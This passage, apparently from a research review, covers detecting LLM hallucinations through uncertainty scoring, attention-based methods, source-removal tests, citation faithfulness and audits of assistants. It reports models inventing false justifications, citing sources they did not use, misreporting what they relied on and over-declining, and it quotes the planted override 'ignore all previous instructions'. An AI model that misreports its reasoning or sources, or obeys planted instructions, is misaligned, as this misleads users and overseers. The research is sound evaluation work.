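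For most combinations of model and benchmark, this corrected agreement was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, so sampling is still informative for commercial models. But the correction only makes the estimate of agreement more accurate, and as Wang's team notes, a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Reasoning before answering may make the remaining errors harder to detect. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as multiplying matrices, where software can check every element exactly. Reasoning made the models more accurate, but their confidence scores became worse at separating right elements from wrong ones. These scores came from token probabilities and the models' own statements, not from repeated samples,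 so the result is only indirect evidence about SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy. A direct test would run those methods on current models and, as Kim's team recommends, report repeated errors, correctable errors and expressions of uncertainty separately. A single average could look good even if the detector never caught a repeated error.

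## How earlier words lead to later errors

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A model that makes one mistake may therefore write other false statements that fit it, including some it would have labeled as false if asked about them separately.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, demonstrated this with ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, designed so that a model defending a wrong answer would have to give a false reason that is easy to check:

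| Question | Right answer | Example of a false reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number (between 1,000 and 20,000) prime? | always yes | 10733 is 3 × 3577 |
| Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? | always no | John P. Hale of New Hampshire attended the University of Pennsylvania |
| Given these 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can one fly from B to E? | always no | a flight from K to G that is not on the list |

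ChatGPT began 98% of its replies with "yes" or "no", and GPT-4 began 96% that way. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%. Both models went on to justify every wrong answer. When asked in a new session about the false reason alone, for example whether 10733 is divisible by 3, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models therefore gave most of the false reasons because they had already written a wrong answer, which only a false reason could support, and not because they lacked knowledge.

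The wrong answers themselves probably came from answering too early. A model does a fixed amount of computation before each token, but tracing a route or testing a number for factors takes several steps in sequence. If the first token has to be the answer, the model may have to guess. The mathematical results behind this explanation apply only to large enough problems, so they don't prove that 12 flights are too many for a model to check before it answers.

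The recognition rates may be somewhat too high, because the right reply to the follow-up question was "no" whenever the claim was false. A model inclined to say "no" would appear to recognize more false claims than it did. This can't explain the whole result, since the models' original mistakes on two of the three sets were "yes" answers. Asking about true claims as well would give more reliable rates.

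### Models that reason before they answer

When the team told the models to think step by step, the error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, to at most 10% on the primes and to at most 30% on the flights. But mistakes in the reasoning could still snowball. In one flight puzzle, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, although in a separate session it could identify the third as nonexistent. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers involved a false claim that it could identify as false in a separate session. Reasoning first therefore reduced snowballing mainly by reducing the number of wrong answers.

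More recent evidence is mostly about models' confidence. In *LoRU*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B write out its reasoning on 100 hard search questions. A step tended to be uncertain when the step before it was, with a correlation of 0.46. But Amit's team found that confidence scores can become less useful for finding errors when a model reasons before answering, even though the model makes fewer errors.

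### Why a false word can look certain

A token's probability depends on everything the model has already written, so a false word that follows naturally from an earlier false word can have a high probability. Many checkers treat a low token probability as a warning, so they can miss these errors.

Suppose a model writes that Gustave Eiffel studied medicine and became a surgeon, where "medicine" and "surgeon" are each one token. The model gives "medicine" a probability of 0.20. It then gives "surgeon" 0.90 because "medicine" is already in the text. A checker that flags tokens with a probability below 0.5 catches the first error and misses the second.

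The 0.90 answers the question "How likely is 'surgeon' if he studied medicine?" A checker needs to know how likely it is overall. If we read the probabilities as the model's confidence that each word is right, and assume a 5% chance that he was a surgeon without having studied medicine, then

P(surgeon) = 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.22.

By this measure, the second word is almost as doubtful as the first. Several methods try to make this kind of correction using *attention*, the mechanism that gives each earlier token a weight controlling how much it contributes to computing the next one. Each layer of a model has many attention *heads*, each with its own weights.

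### Focus: passing on a penalty

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, introduced a method that needs only the finished text. A second, open model reads the text and calculates how probable each token was. The method, Focus, then gives token *i* a suspicion score:

h_i = −log p_i + 2^(H_i),

where p_i is the token's probability and H_i is the entropy, in bits, of all the tokens that could have come next. The second term is roughly the number of options the model was choosing among. Focus scores only names and other nouns, which it calls keywords, and adds a penalty to each one:

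ĥ_i = h_i + γ × Σ w_ij ĥ_j, summed over every earlier keyword j.

The weights w_ij come from token *i*'s attention to the earlier keywords, rescaled to add up to 1. The constant γ, set to 0.9, makes the penalty fade as it passes from word to word. In the Eiffel example, if we leave out the entropy term and use natural logarithms, "medicine" scores 1.61 and "surgeon" scores 0.11. The penalty raises the score for "surgeon" to 0.11 + 0.9 × 1.61, or about 1.55.

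One of the GPT-3 biographies used to test SelfCheckGPT wrongly says that the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto competed at the 2012 Summer Olympics, then repeats the claim two sentences later. The second "2012" had a much higher probability than the first, and the model attended strongly to the earlier phrase when producing the second one.

Focus also corrects for words that look doubtful only because the sentence could have gone in another direction. "Caquatto was born in" could continue with a year or a town, so even the right year gets a low probability. Focus inserts the type of the coming name or date into the text, so that years compete mainly with other years. It also adjusts for rare words, which models tend to underrate. The team added these parts one at a time, using LLaMA 30B as the reading model:

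| Version | AUC-PR, inaccurate sentences | AUC-PR, accurate sentences | Correlation with people, passages (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of all tokens | 82.1 | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| Keywords only | 83.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 |
| With the penalty | 86.7 | 54.9 | 59.1 |
| With name and date types | 88.9 | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| With the rare-word adjustment | 89.8 | 65.7 | 77.2 |

The penalty helped find inaccurate sentences, but knowing the type of the next word improved agreement with human judgments far more. The full method beat the versions of SelfCheckGPT that Zhang and colleagues compared it with, the best of which scored 87.3 on inaccurate sentences. It did not beat SelfCheckGPT's later prompt version, which scored 93.4 on the same sentences. Zhang and colleagues left that version out because it was new and needed many ChatGPT queries.

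The penalty also makes later words look more suspicious, whether or not they are true. Suppose every keyword has a score of 1 before the penalty and attends only to the previous keyword. The scores then become 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. A true word late in a biography could therefore score almost ten times as high as an equally probable word at the start.

False alarms are a wider problem for confidence-based methods. *HalluEntity* (2025) tested five of them and found that they struggled to locate false content and tended to flag too much. Passing uncertainty forward improved Focus in these tests, but the paper concludes that token probabilities don't separate true and false content well enough to be a reliable starting point.

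### Learning how one word depends on another

Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, argue that a hand-written rule like Focus's penalty is unlikely to capture how one word's reliability depends on another's. They train a small model to estimate it. Their method, called trainable attention-based dependency (TAD), starts from the same formula as the Eiffel calculation:

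P(t_i) = P(t_i | t_{i−1} is right) × P(t_{i−1}) + G × (1 − P(t_{i−1})).

Here P(t_i) is the chance that token *i* is right. The first factor comes from the language model, and P(t_{i−1}) comes from the previous step. The unknown is G, the chance that the token is right even though the one before it is wrong. In the Eiffel example, G was the assumed 5%.

To train the estimator of G, the team has the language model answer questions that come with reference answers. A generated token counts as right if it appears in the reference, and the formula can then be solved for G:

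G = (P(t_i) − P(t_i | t_{i−1} is right) × P(t_{i−1})) / (1 − P(t_{i−1})).

G is undefined if the previous token is certainly right, but the term containing G is then zero. A linear regression then learns to predict G from the two probabilities and the attention between the two tokens. The method processes a new answer from left to right and needs no reference.

The labels are crude because they count a true word as wrong if the reference doesn't contain it, and count "1889" as right even if the answer attaches it to the wrong event. A second version reduces this problem by also considering how well the whole answer matches the reference. Another limitation is that the formula uses only the previous token, although "surgeon" would normally come several tokens after "medicine". The team justifies this by showing that Gemma 7B gave the previous token more attention than any other in 76% of cases,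 but the most important earlier word may not be the one with the most attention.

The tests used three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and nine datasets, three each of summaries, long answers and short answers. The main measure was the *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR). To calculate it, an evaluator discards the most uncertain answers first and measures the quality of the rest. A PRR of 0 means discarding by uncertainty works no better than discarding at random, and 1 means the order is perfect.

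The two versions of TAD ranked first and second among 16 methods, while Focus came third from last. TAD's largest gains were on summaries. With Gemma 7B on the BBC articles, TAD reached a PRR of 0.54, against 0.08 for the best other method, when ROUGE-L measured summary quality. That result needs caution, given how much ROUGE-based labels inflated the scores of other detectors. When AlignScore, a trained checker, measured quality instead, the gain was smaller but still large, from 0.06 to 0.38. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, the plain probability of the whole answer did better than TAD (0.83 against 0.78), as expected when there are few earlier words that could be wrong.

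TAD's advantage depends partly on training data that resembles the test data. With Llama 3 8B, its PRR on the BBC summaries fell from 0.58 to 0.21 when TAD was trained only on the other datasets. This was still better than the untrained methods in the comparison. The published version, *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2025), also feeds the uncertainty scores of earlier tokens into the regression and trains it in two stages. It reports substantial improvements over trained and untrained methods on ten datasets.

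### RAUQ: finding the useful attention heads

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, detect errors without labelled data. They noticed that a few attention heads usually give the previous token a high weight, but that this weight drops when the model writes something false. For example, when asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, Llama 3.1 8B wrote "falcon", though the right answer was gloves and a dagger. In one head, attention to the previous token fell sharply at "falcon". Averaging all the heads in a layer largely hid the effect.

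Their method, RAUQ, has four steps:

1. In each layer, choose the head that gives the previous token the most attention on average over the answer.
2. Set the confidence of the first token, c_1, to its probability. For each later token, calculate c_i = α × p_i + (1 − α) × a_i × c_{i−1}, where p_i is the token's probability and a_i is the chosen head's attention to the previous token.
3. Average −log c_i over the answer to get the layer's uncertainty.
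4. Take the highest uncertainty from the middle third of the layers.

For ordinary text-continuation models, α is 0.2. If the attention between the two Eiffel tokens is 0.5, the confidence of "surgeon" is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.26. If the first word had a confidence of 0.95, the result would be 0.56. For models trained to follow instructions, α is 0.9 and an entropy-based score replaces the probability. Earlier words then have much less influence, so the method corrects less for snowballing in the models most people use.

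The team tested nine models on 12 datasets of questions, summaries and translations, and compared RAUQ with 15 other methods. On questions and translations, RAUQ did best on average with each of the four models in the main comparison. With Gemma 2 9B, it beat the next best method by 0.051 PRR on translations and 0.017 on summaries. It came second on summaries for two of the other models. Trained methods, including TAD, did slightly better than RAUQ on data like their training data but much worse elsewhere.

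Attention alone was a weak signal on Llama 3.1 8B, where an earlier attention-only method averaged a PRR of 0.07. Choosing the right heads and ignoring the prompt doubled this to 0.14. The full method, RAUQ, which adds token probabilities and carries confidence forward, reached 0.41. It added 0.3% to the running time, compared with 450% for semantic entropy, which needs repeated samples. Like sampling, though, RAUQ can miss common misconceptions, which made up most of the errors it rated as safe on TruthfulQA. If the model assigns a high probability to the first false word, RAUQ has little uncertainty to carry forward to later words.

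### Do earlier errors cause later ones?

These methods use attention to infer which earlier words influenced a later one. But researchers only observe attention weights as the model writes, and the later word might have been the same without the earlier one. Showing that one word caused another requires changing the first, keeping everything else the same and checking whether the second changes. In RAUQ, replacing attention with a different measure of influence lowered the PRR by only 0.4% on average, so the method's success is not evidence that attention weights in particular identify the cause of an error.

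Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGaze*, describe their method as a move from "passive observation to active intervention". It represents an answer as a network in which the tokens are points and the attention weights are links. A trained detector reads the network and labels the answer as true or false. To find the links that matter, the method calculates

S = |A × ∂L/∂A|

for each link, where A is the attention weight and L is the detector's error. The derivative estimates how much a tiny change in the link would change that error. A small neural network uses these values to strengthen some links and weaken others before the detector gives its verdict.

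Because the intervention changes the detector's input after the language model has finished writing, it can show which links the detector relies on, but not whether the model would have written a different word if a link had been weaker. Calculating the detector's error also requires the correct label, which nobody has for a new answer, so any practical use needs a substitute, such as the detector's own verdict.

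The gains over HaluGNN, a similar detector with unaltered links, varied by model. On TruthfulQA, ROC-AUC rose from 0.839 to 0.868 for Qwen2 7B and from 0.865 to 0.885 for Mistral 7B, but only from 0.8803 to 0.8805 for Llama 2 7B. The paper's headline improvement of 3.3% is close only to the Qwen2 gain. Removing the sensitivity values usually lowered the F1 score, which suggests that they help the detector but doesn't establish how errors spread.

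The LoRU experiments come closer to a causal test because they change the language model's input. Zhang and colleagues first found that the 0.46 correlation between neighbouring reasoning steps fell to 0.17 after they subtracted each answer's average uncertainty, so much of the correlation came from some answers being more uncertain throughout. They state that these observational results "do not establish causal propagation".

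They then built two-step chains of questions. An invented example is "Whose company built the Eiffel Tower?" followed by "Where was that person born?" They supplied either the right first answer or a wrong one, such as Ferdinand de Lesseps, and had Llama 3.1 8B answer the second question. They measured the model's confidence in that second answer twice, once after the whole chain and once after the direct question "Where was Ferdinand de Lesseps born?" The answer was the same both times, so any difference in confidence came from the text before it.

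In 63.7% of 1,042 chains, the model was more confident in the same words after the whole chain. The average token became about 1.35 times as probable (a rise of 0.30 in log probability). This is good evidence that earlier text changes a model's confidence. But the effect did not differ reliably between right first answers and clearly wrong ones, and the model's uncertainty about the first answer did not predict it, so a rise in confidence is not a sign of an error. A doubtful first step is still a reason to doubt a conclusion that depends on it.

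LoRU, the method that the team built from these findings, does not pass a penalty forward. It ranks each token's uncertainty against the 20 tokens before it:

r_t = (number of lower values + half the number of equal values) / 20.

A token that stands out from its neighbours gets a rank near 1. In a longer version of the Eiffel sentence, "medicine" would probably stand out but "surgeon" would not. That may be enough to mark the whole answer as risky, though it wouldn't locate the second error. One version of LoRU scores the most unusual stretch of five tokens, another takes the top-ranked token from each block of 20, and a third gives more weight to sentences with high ranks.

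The best version improved ROC-AUC in 76.9% of 65 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method, with an average relative gain of 5.5%. However, the best version was chosen from two or three after the results were known. If each version independently had an even chance of helping, the best of two would improve the score 75% of the time and the best of three 88%. The versions are probably not independent, so the chance rates would be lower, but the 76.9% is still weak evidence. There is stronger evidence for the version using blocks, which improved results in 14 of 15 comparisons on a set of four-step factual questions.

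### What access each method needs

| Method | Needed from the model that wrote the answer | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | the finished text | an open model to read it |
| TAD | token probabilities and attention weights | reference answers for training |
| RAUQ | token probabilities and attention weights | no labelled data |
| CausalGaze | attention weights and internal activations from one layer | labelled answers for training |
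| LoRU | token-level uncertainty scores | an existing scoring method to modify |

Users of closed models could run Focus, or some versions of LoRU if the service reports token probabilities.

None of these methods compares a claim with a source. If a model repeats the wrong date from the Eiffel passage and adds that the tower is in Paris, both claims may have high probabilities, the first because the passage contains it and the second because the model learned it in training. A low uncertainty score doesn't show which claim the passage supports. Focus might flag the date, because the model that reads the answer isn't given the passage. Attention to the passage doesn't show that it supports a claim either, since a model can attend to a sentence and still misreport it. Removing the passage can test whether the answer depended on it, but someone still has to read the passage to know whether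 it supports the claim.

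## Removing the source to see whether the answer depended on it

The Eiffel passage supports the claim that Eiffel's company built the tower. But a model would very probably have written the same thing without the passage, because the fact is common in training data. Comparing the claim with the passage therefore can't show whether the model used the passage. To find that out, a researcher has to ask whether the model would have made the claim without it.

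Support and dependence can come apart in either direction:

| Claim | Does the passage support it? | Would the model probably write it without the passage? |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel's company built the tower | yes | yes |
| The tower opened in 1899 | yes | no |
| The tower stands in Paris | no | yes |
| Eiffel's company went public in 1899 | no | no |

The last claim is a misreading of "opened to the public". It depends on the passage, which doesn't support it.

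### CoCo: masking the source and rescoring the words

*Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents CoCo, a score for summaries based on the counterfactual question. CoCo starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with four variables: the facts of an event (C), the source document (X), the language habits that a writer or model has learned (K), and the summary (Y). The source depends on the facts and the language habits (C → X and K → X), and the summary depends on the source and the language habits (X → Y and K → Y).

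Language habits supply grammar, but they can also supply false details. If "green leaves" was a common phrase in the training text, a model may write it in a summary of an article about red maple leaves. Xie's team therefore wants to isolate the effect of X on Y. Let Y(x, k) be the output with source x and habits k, and let a star mean that the source or the habits are missing. Then

total effect = Y(x, k) − Y(x\*, k\*)

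effect of habits = Y(x\*, k) − Y(x\*, k\*)

effect of source = total effect − effect of habits = Y(x, k) − Y(x\*, k).

Nobody can run a summariser that has no language habits, but the terms with k\* cancel, leaving a comparison between the same model with and without the source.

The score takes four steps:

1. Choose the key words of the summary, such as nouns and verbs. Words like "the" are so predictable that they would swamp the score.
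2. Mask the parts of the source that are relevant to those words. Removing the whole text would be closer to the theory, but summarisers never see an empty source in training and may then give every word a probability near zero.
3. Have a scoring model calculate the probability of each key word twice, once with the full source (X) and once with the masked one (X′). Both times it also sees the earlier words of the summary.
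4. Average the drops over the n key words:

CoCo = (1/n) × Σ [P(word | X, earlier words) − P(word | X′, earlier words)].

In one example, an article reports that Tiger Woods completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta National on Monday. The summary reads "The American completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta on Monday." Masking lowers the probability of "Monday" by 0.63, "Augusta" by 0.41 and "American" by only 0.03. If these were the only key words, the summary would score (0.63 + 0.41 + 0.03) / 3, or 0.36. "American" should score low because the article doesn't give Woods's nationality, even though he is American.

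A small drop in probability is ambiguous. A fall from 0.05 to 0.02 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.92 are both drops of 0.03. In the first case, the source gives little reason to expect the word. In the second, the scoring model could predict the word without the source, because it learned the fact in training or because earlier words in the summary make the word predictable. An article stating that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris fully supports the word "Paris", but CoCo would probably give it a low score.

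The team compared CoCo with human ratings of consistency on three collections and tried masks of different sizes. These are the correlations:

| Method | CNN and Daily Mail (235 summaries) | BBC (239 summaries) | SummEval (1,200 summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo, masking single words | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| CoCo, masking five words around each key word | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| CoCo, masking sentences | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
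| CoCo, masking the whole document | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Best other method in the comparison | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Xie's team suggests that a small mask lets the model guess the missing words from their surroundings, while a very large one pushes all the scores towards zero. The differences between mask sizes are mostly small. On the BBC summaries, even CoCo's lead over the best other method is smaller than the standard error of a single correlation (about 0.06). CoCo's lead on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries depends on which result is used for the question-and-answer method from Wang's team. Wang's team reported a correlation of 0.55, but Xie's rerun gave only 0.31. CoCo's lead over the original figure is only 0.04.

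Xie's team deliberately used an independent scoring model, a summariser called BART, so that CoCo could score any summary, including one written by a person. CoCo therefore measures how much the source helps BART predict the summary's words, not how much the source influenced the original writer. The score is evidence about support more than about dependence.

A related experiment on long answers came closer to testing the system that wrote them. Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues (2021), in *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks*, proposed subtracting the CoCo score for randomly chosen documents from the score for retrieved ones. They report that their system's answers stayed the same whichever documents it retrieved, though they call for more extensive experiments. Dong, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Generating Factually Consistent Text Summaries*, used the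 subtraction during writing to steer a summariser away from words it would have chosen even without the source. Most of their consistency scores rose, but their summaries overlapped somewhat less with the journalists' summaries.

### ContextCite: which sentences moved the writer

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply the removal test to the model that wrote the answer. They distinguish sources that *support* a statement from sources that *cause* a model to write it, and look for the second kind. The method works as follows:

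1. Split the supplied text into sentences.
2. Make 32 shortened versions of the text, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, calculate how probable the model would find the statement it originally wrote.
4. Convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. Then fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its score.

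Suppose the model gives "1899" a probability of 0.90 with the whole Eiffel passage and 0.01 without the second sentence. The log-odds fall from 2.2 to −4.6, so the second sentence gets a weight of about 6.8. If removing the first sentence instead lowers the probability only to 0.88, the first sentence gets a weight of about 0.2.

One of the team's examples has 98 sentences, and 32 versions would normally be too few to estimate a weight for each. But a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, so the team uses LASSO, a fitting method that sets most weights to zero. The number of versions needed then grows mainly with the number of sentences that matter, and only slowly with the length of the text. The method still takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, though one set of runs covers every statement in the answer.

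In tests with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest generally lowered the statement's probability more than removing those chosen by other methods. Choosing sentences by attention weight worked almost as well with Llama but poorly with Phi-3-mini, which is another reason not to treat attention as proof that a sentence influenced the statement.

ContextCite's scores can also help check answers. When Llama 3 8B judged whether its own answers were correct, it did substantially better with only the top-ranked sentences than with the whole text. If a model has misread a sentence, ContextCite can rank that sentence at the top, whereas a search for text that supports the answer might find nothing. It also ranked planted instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions", as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

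Low scores are harder to interpret. If two sentences contain the same fact, removing either one changes little, and a linear model may not capture that the answer needs at least one of them. A fact the language model can state without the source gets a low score even when the source supports it. A statement that follows from an earlier one can also get a low score. After "He was born in 1990", the model can write "He is 34 years old" without using the source again. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, for example by leaving "he" to refer to a different person.

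### Citations added after the fact

A model can cite a source that supports its statement without having used that source to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document also helped cause it. If a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds and cites a document that says the same, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The paper calls this *post-rationalization*.

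To look for it, the team tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to write answers with citations:

1. The model answered questions from real users, with five Wikipedia passages for each, and cited passages for particular phrases.
2. The team took a cited phrase, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document. On its own, the phrase supports nothing.
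3. The model answered again with the altered document among its sources. In 63% to 70% of cases, the new answer contained the same phrase, so the team could check whether the model now cited the altered document for it.

The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had previously rated it relevant without citing it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

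The 57% figure is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, although the paper's abstract describes it as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. The passage the model originally cited could also still be among the sources, so the model may have taken its answer from that passage and then cited the altered document too because the words matched. The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ chose some citations by matching words, but weaker evidence that its answers came from memory. It also covers only one model, from 2024.

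Changing the fact in a document shows more clearly whether the model used the document. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) uses documents such as "The capital of France is Tokyo". The answer "Tokyo" almost certainly came from the document, while "Paris" probably came from the model's memory.

Asking the model what it relied on takes less computation than removing the source, but it is unreliable. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven frontier models on questions that came with a user's suggested answer. It counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present but at most once in four tries when it was absent. Every model had to end its reply by naming what it had relied on. Nine of the models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the influential cases. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of them, but also in 65%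 of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Further training on the results of removal tests raised the balanced accuracy of four open models to between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with at most 0.66 for the frontier models.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a model used a document, so researchers must examine its internal computation. This is right for cases where the model would have given the same answer without the document. If it takes "Paris" from a document but would have written "Paris" anyway, a removal test finds no dependence. Removal does show whether the model needed the source, which is often what a user wants to know.

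### Fact-checking models that keep their verdicts

A checker can also ignore its evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, gave models a claim and a set of sentences. The models had to answer "support", "refute" or "not enough information" and list the sentences they relied on. The team then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating the process for four rounds. A model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the relevant sentences are gone.

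The main test used FEVER, a collection of claims about facts in Wikipedia. The table, calculated from the team's published scores, gives the share of claims on which a model's verdict matched the original label. A lower share is better after a removal.

| Model | All evidence | After one removal | After four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
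| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with removals | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng's team concludes that untrained models rely more on memory than on the evidence. That conclusion is too strong for Gemini and Qwen. They had changed nearly all their original verdicts by the fourth round, and verdicts based on memory should have stayed the same. Many of the verdicts they kept after one removal probably rested on other sentences that also settled the claim, a limitation the team acknowledges.

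Memory better explains the verdicts that GPT-4o-mini and Llama kept to the end. On scientific and COVID-19 claims, all four untrained models lost at least 92% of their initial accuracy by the fourth round. The models may have memorised more of the Wikipedia facts than of the facts behind these claims.

Standard fine-tuning produced the most accurate Llama model, but its behaviour without evidence was nearly the worst possible. All its training examples included enough evidence to decide the claim, so the training didn't teach it when to answer "not enough information". Its fixed verdicts may therefore reflect a tendency to always choose a side as much as knowledge of the facts. Deng's team corrected this by training the model on each claim twice, with and without the evidence. The improvement carried over to the other collections, but accuracy with full evidence fell from 84% to 75% on climate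 claims.

### Does dependence matter if the source supports the answer?

One view is that support is enough. A reader who opens the cited page and finds the claim there can rely on it as much as on the page itself, however the model arrived at it. Rashkin's "according to" test takes this approach, as do audits of the citations in commercial products. An answer that the model would have given anyway may even be better evidence of truth. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model that would have agreed with a user without the suggestion offers independent corroboration, while one that only repeats the suggestion adds nothing. (With documents, the corroboration is weaker if the model learned the fact from the same page.)

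The opposing view is that an answer from memory will fail when the source differs from what the model learned. Suppose a company's model ignores the company's price list and answers from memory, and 95% of the prices match what it learned in training. A test of whether the price list supports the model's answers would pass 95% of them. If the company then changes 200 prices, the model gets all 200 wrong, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier test. Wallat and colleagues add that documents in law and medicine can be so complex that checking support is difficult, so readers may have to trust that the model used them.

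If someone has carefully checked that a source supports a claim, the claim is supported even if the model wrote it from memory. Whether a model's answers depend on its sources matters for predicting how the system will behave on sources that nobody has checked yet. Developers should therefore test for this dependence before release, preferably with documents that contradict common knowledge. They should also test whether the sources support the answers, because a model that misreads a source or follows an instruction hidden in it also depends on that source.

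### Declining when the documents lack the answer

A system that should answer only from its documents also needs to decline when they don't contain the answer. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, included this requirement in a measure called Trust-Score. DeCLaRe Lab's slides on this work give an example. A user asks where Barack Obama was born, and the documents give his date of birth but not the place. The model replies that he was born in Hawaii on 4 August 1961 and cites the document with the date. The reply is true, but by this standard the model should have declined. The slides suggest that the usual definition of groundedness would accept the reply. A strict definition such as Rashkin's would reject it because nothing in the documents supports "Hawaii".

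Trust-Score is the average of three F1 scores:

Trust-Score = (F1 for declining correctly + F1 for correct answers + F1 for citations) / 3.

The first part averages the F1 scores for declining and for answering. A question counts as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. The second part counts only the reference claims that the documents contain, so a model gets no credit for adding the others from memory. The third part measures whether the citations support each statement and whether each citation is needed.

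On ASQA, one of the test collections, 610 of the 948 questions are answerable. A model that answers every question has a recall of 1 and a precision of 610/948 for answering, which gives an F1 of 0.78. Its F1 for declining is 0, so the first part of its score is 0.39, however good its answers are.

The team trained models on 19,000 pairs of good and bad responses, including refusals. On ASQA, Llama 3 8B reached a Trust-Score of 69.2, compared with 56.7 for an earlier training method that almost never refused to answer. The gain came from better refusals and citations, while the F1 for correct answers fell from 62.3 to 53.9.

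The score can also reward too much caution. On ExpertQA, a model that answered every question got 23.9 out of 100 for the first part, which implies that about 31% of the questions were answerable. The trained Llama 3 8B answered only 16% of all the questions, so it must have declined at least 48% of the answerable ones. Its Trust-Score was still 54.9, slightly above GPT-4's 54.7.

Trust-Score tests only indirectly whether an answer depended on the documents. Questions that can't be answered from the documents work like a removal test, because a model that answers them correctly must be using something else. On answerable questions, an answer from memory can still get full marks if it matches the documents and cites them.

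Song and colleagues acknowledge that in many applications, a model is expected to use its own knowledge as well. For these applications, Wallat's team suggests a less drastic rule, under which an answer from memory either has no citation or names the model as the source. The user who asked about Obama would still learn that he was born in Hawaii, and know that the documents didn't provide the answer.

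## Audits of systems in public use

Most of the tests so far used supplied documents, fixed questions or models that researchers ran themselves. Commercial assistants also search the live web, choose pages and add links to their answers. In an audit, people put questions to the finished product and grade its answers. Audits reveal problems that benchmarks with fixed documents leave out, such as dead links, old news presented as current and satire quoted as fact.

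### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures for answers with links. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose an assistant answers a question about the Eiffel Tower and lists three pages, A, B and C:

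| Statement | Pages cited | Cited pages that support it | Listed pages that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel's company built the tower | A | A | A, B |
| It opened in 1889 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| It stands in Paris | none | none | B |
| The City of Paris owns it | C | none | none |

Two of the four statements pass, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the four citations are good, so citation precision is 75%. All four statements are true. The one about Paris fails because it has no link to a source, even though page B would confirm it.

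Human graders checked answers from four search products of early 2023 (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and found an average citation recall of 51.5% and an average citation precision of 74.5%. The graders tended to find answers with worse citations more fluent and more useful.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE, which uses an entailment model to compare each statement with the passages it cites. ALCE supplies a fixed collection of passages, so it tests models and not products. Neither measure shows whether a statement is true, or whether the model used the cited source or added the citation afterward.

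### News

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked each assistant the same 30 questions, taken from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Journalists rated 2,709 responses in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had written them. They checked for factual errors, altered quotations, poor sourcing, opinion presented as fact, added editorial comment and missing context. A factual error was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

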